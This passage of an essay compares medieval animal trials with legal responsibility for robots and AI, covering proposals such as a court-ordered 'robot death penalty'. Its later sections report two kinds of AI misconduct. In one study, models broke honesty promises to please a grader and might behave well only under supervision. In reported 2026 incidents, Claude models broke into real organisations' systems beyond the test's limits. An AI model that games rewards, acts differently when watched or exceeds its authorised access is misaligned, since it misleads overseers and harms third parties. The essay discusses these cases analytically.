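If no repair works, Lemley and Casey propose what they call the "robot death penalty". A court would shut down a robot that was doing unjustified harm nobody could stop, either because nobody understood how the robot worked or because the harm was inseparable from its programming. Despite the name, the purpose is to prevent harm, not to exact retribution. They describe it at one point as a sort of deterrence, but a robot that has stopped running cannot anticipate a penalty, so the shutdown prevents harm by removing its cause.

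They compare it to the orders that courts already make to kill pets that repeatedly attack people. Such an order depends on the danger the dog presents, so the court doesn't need to decide whether the dog understood that biting was wrong. The article doesn't mention the medieval animal trials or deodand, and its closest examples are these pets and the puppy.

Companies already shut down robots without waiting for a judge. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours because Twitter users had taught it to post racist remarks. Lemley and Casey want courts to order shutdowns only rarely. A robot that has taught itself may do good and harm by the same unusual method, so shutting it down would end both. They would require strong evidence that the harm outweighs the good and that no milder remedy would work. The order they describe would delete the code rather than scrap one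 machine, so it could also disable robots belonging to people who had no part in the case. Those owners are entitled to a hearing before they lose their property. A shutdown can be reversed, however, as long as a copy of the code survives, and engineers may be able to restore a version that worked.

Their caution is in tension with another suggestion in the same article, that the law might shut down the worst 10 per cent of robots of each type every year to push manufacturers to improve. Under that policy, a robot could be switched off for being worse than its competitors, even if it did more good than harm.

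### Who benefits when people blame the machine

Danaher is more concerned about the people who might escape blame. He thinks people who blame a robot are deceiving themselves, and he warns that manufacturers could exploit this. A company that wanted its robot to take the blame could make it look human and explain little of what it was doing. The danger is greatest when the manufacturer is at fault.

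He also fears that, if the public demands a culprit, courts might scapegoat programmers by stretching the meaning of gross negligence to cover those who could not have foreseen what their robot would do. A retributivist should object to both outcomes, because the punishment either misses the person who deserves it or falls on someone who does not.

Danaher warns that companies could design robots to attract blame, but he gives no example of one doing so. Blaming an AI also doesn't always protect the company behind it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI often shifted its share of the blame to the victim or the user. But the experiment did not test systems built to attract blame, so it does not show whether Danaher's warning is right.

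### Animals, objects and AI in one history

Wilson (2024), in *Governing “Things”*, an article in the Virginia Journal of Law and Technology, discusses the punishment of animals, objects and AI together. He thinks people have a deep urge to avenge wrongs, and mentions research in which infants too young to talk were delighted to see a thieving puppet beaten. His examples include the pig of 1494, which he takes from Evans, and a stray dog that died in the electric chair in Kentucky in 1926 for trying to kill a child. The Persian king Xerxes had the strait of the Hellespont whipped after a storm destroyed his bridge across it, and in Wilson's view it made no difference to Xerxes that the water could not feel the lashes.

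Wilson calls it absurd to try animals and objects. He takes his standard for responsibility from Immanuel Kant's principle that "ought implies can", which means nobody can hold an agent responsible for doing wrong unless it was able to do right. This is close to the medieval jurists' maxim about understanding. After examining attempts to apply retribution to AI, he turns to ways of governing it without retribution. His history extends to the modern practice of algorithmic disgorgement, in which a regulator makes a company delete a program that the company built with data it had no right to use. This takes away the company's gain without anyone having to decide whether the program was guilty.

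Wilson's history is less careful than his argument. He places animals with lawyers and human clothes in early antiquity, although the recorded cases are late medieval or later, and he uses Xerxes to illustrate deodand, a term from English law. His most useful example for a lawyer is the goring ox in the Book of Exodus, where the owner's punishment depends on what he knew. If an ox kills someone, the people must stone it and not eat its flesh, but its owner goes free. If the owner had been warned that the ox was dangerous and failed to keep it in, the ox is still stoned and the owner must die too.

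### Where lawmakers place responsibility

A manufacturer that could not have foreseen its robot's behaviour is like an ox owner who had no warning about his animal. Strict liability can still make the manufacturer pay, because the victim does not have to show that the harm was foreseeable. The European Union has chosen this approach for new AI products.

Strict liability can close the liability gap for such harms but not Danaher's retribution gap, because a manufacturer that pays for an accident it could not have foreseen has done nothing to deserve punishment.

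Lemley and Casey favour this general approach but would not make the company pay for every accident. Many accidents involving driverless cars happen when a human driver runs into one that has done something legal but unexpected, such as stopping completely at a junction. If the company had to pay for those too, careless drivers would have less reason to change, and the company would gain less from making its cars safer. Lemley and Casey would therefore still compare the human's conduct with the robot's.

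Some American states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies in the state to recognise AI, animals, plants or bodies of water as legal persons. Such laws are an obstacle to trying a robot as a defendant with duties of its own. They do not stop a court from taking a dangerous robot from its owner or ordering the company to shut it down, because neither step requires the robot to be a person.

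## Whether the comparison between animals and AI holds

The Idaho and Utah laws put AI and animals on the same list of things that cannot be legal persons. Kate Darling, who works on robot ethics at MIT, also compares the two, arguing in *The New Breed* that animals are a better model for robots than people are. Her reasons are that animals also sense, decide and learn, and that people have long used them for skills that people lack. She uses the animal trials as an example of how not to treat either robots or animals. Only half joking, she told WIRED that some lawyers come close to repeating the trials when they propose to hold a robot itself accountable because nobody could have foreseen the harm.

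Her warning rests on the assumption that the people who held the trials mistakenly thought a pig could follow human rules. Historians disagree about whether they believed this, and if they knew that a pig could not, the trials are a different kind of precedent.

### What the trials were for

Animal trials were not a relic of a more primitive age, which makes a simple version of Evans's explanation, superstition, hard to believe. *Animal Trials* (Dinzelbacher, 2002) reports that the records begin only in the second half of the thirteenth century and that the trials peaked at the same time as witch trials. Professional lawyers conducted them for the usual fees, bishops approved them and university professors discussed them. But educated people can be superstitious too, as the witch trials show.

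Dinzelbacher thinks communities resorted to these trials in emergencies because a trial gave the impression that the authorities were keeping order. Sven Gins, a historian at the University of Groningen, gives a similar explanation in an interview (Gritter 2022, *Medieval animal trials*). In his view, people believed in a fixed order of the world with humans above animals. A pig that killed a child had upset this order, and punishing the pig was a ritual to restore it. Gins says people clearly knew that animals didn't understand the proceedings and felt no guilt.

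Dinzelbacher says the opposite on this last point. In 1452, officials at Lausanne ordered vermin to come and answer the charges against them, and in 1478 the larvae eating Bern's crops were invited to tell the bishop their story. Courts often took the vermin that had "appeared" before them back to the fields to inform the others of the verdict. This practice is hard to dismiss as a formality. The wording of a summons is weaker evidence, because a clerk copying a form written for people would write the same words whatever he believed about larvae. Chassenée, who thought the curse struck at the devil, did not need the insects to understand it. Gins appeals mainly to common sense, saying that medieval people "were not stupid". Beliefs probably varied, and they changed. In 1666, a Protestant church body in Bern reasoned that an ox had never received any law, so it could not sin by breaking one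 or be punished.

The psychologist Humphrey (2011) argues in *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law* that people feared living in a world without laws or reasons, and that courts made sense of senseless events by redefining them as crimes. He uses Evans's odder cases to show that other motives are not enough to explain the trials. Greeks threw a statue into the sea for falling on a man, and Russians exiled a bell to Siberia, so revenge cannot have been the only motive. Pope Stephen VI tried the corpse of his predecessor, which was no danger to anyone, so the motive cannot have been only to protect society either. Humphrey's explanation is close to Berman's idea, which Mulligan borrows, that a trial gives a community a shared account of what happened.

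Humphrey rules out other explanations for the trials too quickly. Xerxes took revenge on a stretch of water, and a pope who tries his predecessor may have political reasons. Humphrey also says that the weevils of Saint-Julien were given their own vineyard, although the page with the judge's decision is lost. England is a more serious problem for Humphrey's account. Pigs and carts killed people for no reason there too, but the courts tried no animals and instead used the deodand, a procedure without a defendant. If the trials met a general human need, the deodand could apparently meet it as well.

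In *Vermin Trials*, the economist Leeson (2013) explains only the church cases. He argues that the Church used them to protect its income from tithes, the share of the harvest that people owed it. People who doubted that the Church's curses could hurt them had less reason to pay. If vermin left after the Church cursed them, the doubters had evidence that its curses worked. In Leeson's model, this evidence was more persuasive when the trial was short, but a short trial also made it more likely that the vermin would still be there at the end, presumably because pests often move on if one waits.

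Dinzelbacher reports that after these trials the clergy held processions and urged the faithful to pay more tithes, which fits this theory. But he also reports that if the pests stayed, the Church explained that God was punishing the people for their sins. With that explanation available, a failed curse would have weakened belief in the Church less than Leeson's model requires.

The lesson for robots depends on which of these explanations is right. If Evans is right, Darling is right to treat the trials as a warning. If Gins or Dinzelbacher is right, a court could perform a ceremony over a robot without supposing that it had a guilty mind, so the robot's lack of understanding would be no objection. Such a ceremony would not be retribution, though, because nobody taking part would think the robot deserved it. It might also do little except make the authorities appear to be acting. Gins mentions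 that a growing number of towns banned pigs from roaming the streets, which must have saved more children than hanging pigs did. On Humphrey's account, people need an explanation, and after a robot accident an engineer's investigation can give a truer one than a verdict can. Leeson's theory is a reason to ask what the institution holding the trial stands to gain from it.

### What a pig could not follow

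The pig did not understand its trial, whatever medieval people believed, but a current AI model could read the charge and draft the defence. It can also reason about how people will judge its behaviour, and there is now experimental evidence that this reasoning affects what it does.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. When the two agree, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One learned that the grader rewarded finishing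 the task while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

A late version of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More training had made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe a product the public used.

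The drone that learned to leave its circle also responded to rewards, but it had no idea of the engineers who carried it back. The o3 versions had some representation of a grader, and their written reasoning sometimes acknowledged that the grader and the developers wanted different things, but this does not make them culpable. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward. A dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is at home shows a simple form of the same dependence, and nobody thinks the dog deserves blame as a person would. Holmes's "bad man" also cares only about penalties, and courts do convict him, but they assume that he could have understood why his act was wrong. The experiment does not test whether the model could have understood this, and suggests only that the promise itself had little effect.

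The result is more useful to someone who wants deterrence, because a model of this kind, unlike a pig, might well change its behaviour in response to a threatened penalty. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only update such a model's beliefs about what is rewarded in which setting. The model could then behave well under supervision and badly elsewhere, and being punished by a court might teach it to recognise courts.

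Accidents during tests in 2026 provide evidence closer to a guilty mind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and the connection was open. The company faulted the models for what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness.

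Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Early on, the model reasoned that if the internet was real, its plan was a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic later reran the episode from various points, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it usually went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

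In criminal law, a reckless person is roughly one who knows of a serious risk and takes it without a good reason. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for a tendency to persist with a task even when this could lead to harm. This definition covers a model's behaviour but not its knowledge. It is hard to establish what Mythos 5 knew. In July, the company said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. The model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

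The medieval maxim about understanding is enough to clear the pig of guilt, but it doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 could be guilty. A court would first have to decide what counts as knowledge in a machine, and the people with the best access to the evidence have not agreed on that.

### One sow and ten thousand cars

Hanging a sow stops it from killing another child and leaves other sows as dangerous as before, but software is different.

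Suppose that a company runs 10,000 driverless cars on the same code, and together they drive 500 million miles a year. A flaw in the code kills one pedestrian for every 100 million miles driven, or five people a year on average. After one of these deaths, a court orders the car that did it to be crushed, but the other 9,999 keep driving with the same flaw. Crushing the car saves an average of one life every 2,000 years, or none if the company replaces it, while correcting the code saves five a year.

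Lemley and Casey write in a footnote that destroying one robot while others run the same code would make no sense, except as a pure case of hitting the robot that hurt you. They acknowledge that the fault may be in one car's hardware, such as a bad sensor, and in that case the car is like the sow. They also mention fleets that pool what each machine learns. In such a fleet, the lesson that led one car to kill may already be in all the others, so the whole fleet has to stop unless engineers can find and isolate that lesson.

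Retribution is hard to apply when 10,000 cars run the same code and one of them hits someone. The judge at Savigny spared the piglets for lack of proof. By the same rule, a court would spare the other 9,999 cars, although each is exactly as dangerous as the one that hit someone. A court could avoid this by treating the code as the offender and the cars as its bodies. But Lemley and Casey also remark that changing a robot's code replaces the robot with a new one. On that view, a routine software update would amount to executing the offender, and few victims would notice it.

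The church courts are a better match for AI than the courts that hanged pigs, because they did not try to identify which individual weevils had damaged the vines. However, they aimed to prevent further damage rather than to exact retribution.

The Claude incidents raise the same problem in a less clear-cut way. Mythos 5 was available only to selected users, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, which anyone could use, had the same underlying model. Fable 5 also had filters, and Anthropic found that these would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Deleting the underlying model to punish Mythos 5 would therefore also have deleted Fable 5, which had not offended.

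The same model can also act differently each time it is run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a separate test of Mythos 5 in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the test permitted in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one of the other incidents, an unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the episode, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, and the company thinks it may have stopped by luck the first time. Reruns like these, which were impossible with the sow of Falaise, let a judge consider what the model tends to do as well as what it did. A judge who considered that tendency would not treat the model leniently for having stopped once.

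### Who made the pig

No person designed the pig, though medieval people would have said that God did. Gins says they saw animals as a kind of machine or robot that ought to work as the "Great Inventor" had programmed it, and they considered an animal that killed someone defective. A court can summon a robot's manufacturer, but no court had jurisdiction over God, and Aquinas thought it blasphemy to curse animals as God's instruments.

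In a 2018 paper, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that the comparison is undermined because people create robots entirely, both the circuits and the code, whereas an animal's owner only trains a creature that nature has supplied. They think manufacturers should be liable for robots because robots are products, not because they resemble animals such as horses. In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher replies that domestic animals are not simply natural, because people have bred them for generations. He adds that large teams build robots from existing parts and programs, and that no one on the team understands the whole robot.

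Danaher adds that owners could control their animals much more closely than they do. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Nobody requires farmers to do this, and Danaher thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. How much control the law expects of a robot's maker may likewise depend on whether people think the robot can suffer. Johnson and Verdicchio are sure it cannot, while Danaher would judge by how it behaves.

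In law, the comparison that Danaher defends shows that an owner can be liable for something that acts on its own, as the owner of a runaway horse is. Because the horse itself is not a defendant, the comparison does not support treating the animal trials as a precedent.

The incidents of 2026 only partly support his reply. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the way Mythos 5 had reasoned, which supports his claim that makers do not fully understand what they make. But breeding pigs over generations is a poor parallel to the choice Anthropic described between two finished versions of Mythos 5. One version had practised on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of forcing a way through. Anthropic released the other, which had not done these exercises. Employees found it much more usable, though it scored slightly worse on tests of its conduct,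 within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably helped to make the model unusually misaligned.

The company also answered for what happened. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, but Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It informed the organisations concerned, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training, and it installed monitors that stop a model when it tries to leave a test environment. It also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

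None of this was a penalty for the models. At the end of August, selected partners still had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic concentrated on its successors and tested them in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of the test runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Asaro held that punishing a learning machine is a clumsy way of editing it, so he would have expected a company with access to the code to skip the punishment.

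It is less clear whether the company deserves punishment. It misjudged evidence that was ambiguous at the time, which falls short of gross negligence. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the Act when the intruder is an AI. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court has yet considered how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion. In terms close to Danaher's retribution gap, a writer for Just Security describes the general problem as one with real victims but "no obvious person to punish".

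A civil claim is easier, and the most likely defendant is the company that made the AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that the dispute in such claims is whether the company should be strictly liable.

Darling can fairly say that this supports her warning, since a trial of Mythos 5 would have drawn attention away from the decision to release that version. She told WIRED that robots differ from animals because corporations create them. But the comparison also has limits that count against her argument. She likened the animals on trial to small children, whom nobody holds fully accountable, and she doubted that anyone could soon program robots to follow human morals. Companies now train models to respect limits, with partial success, and a model that can describe its plan as "NOT okay" before carrying it out is not much like a small child or an animal.
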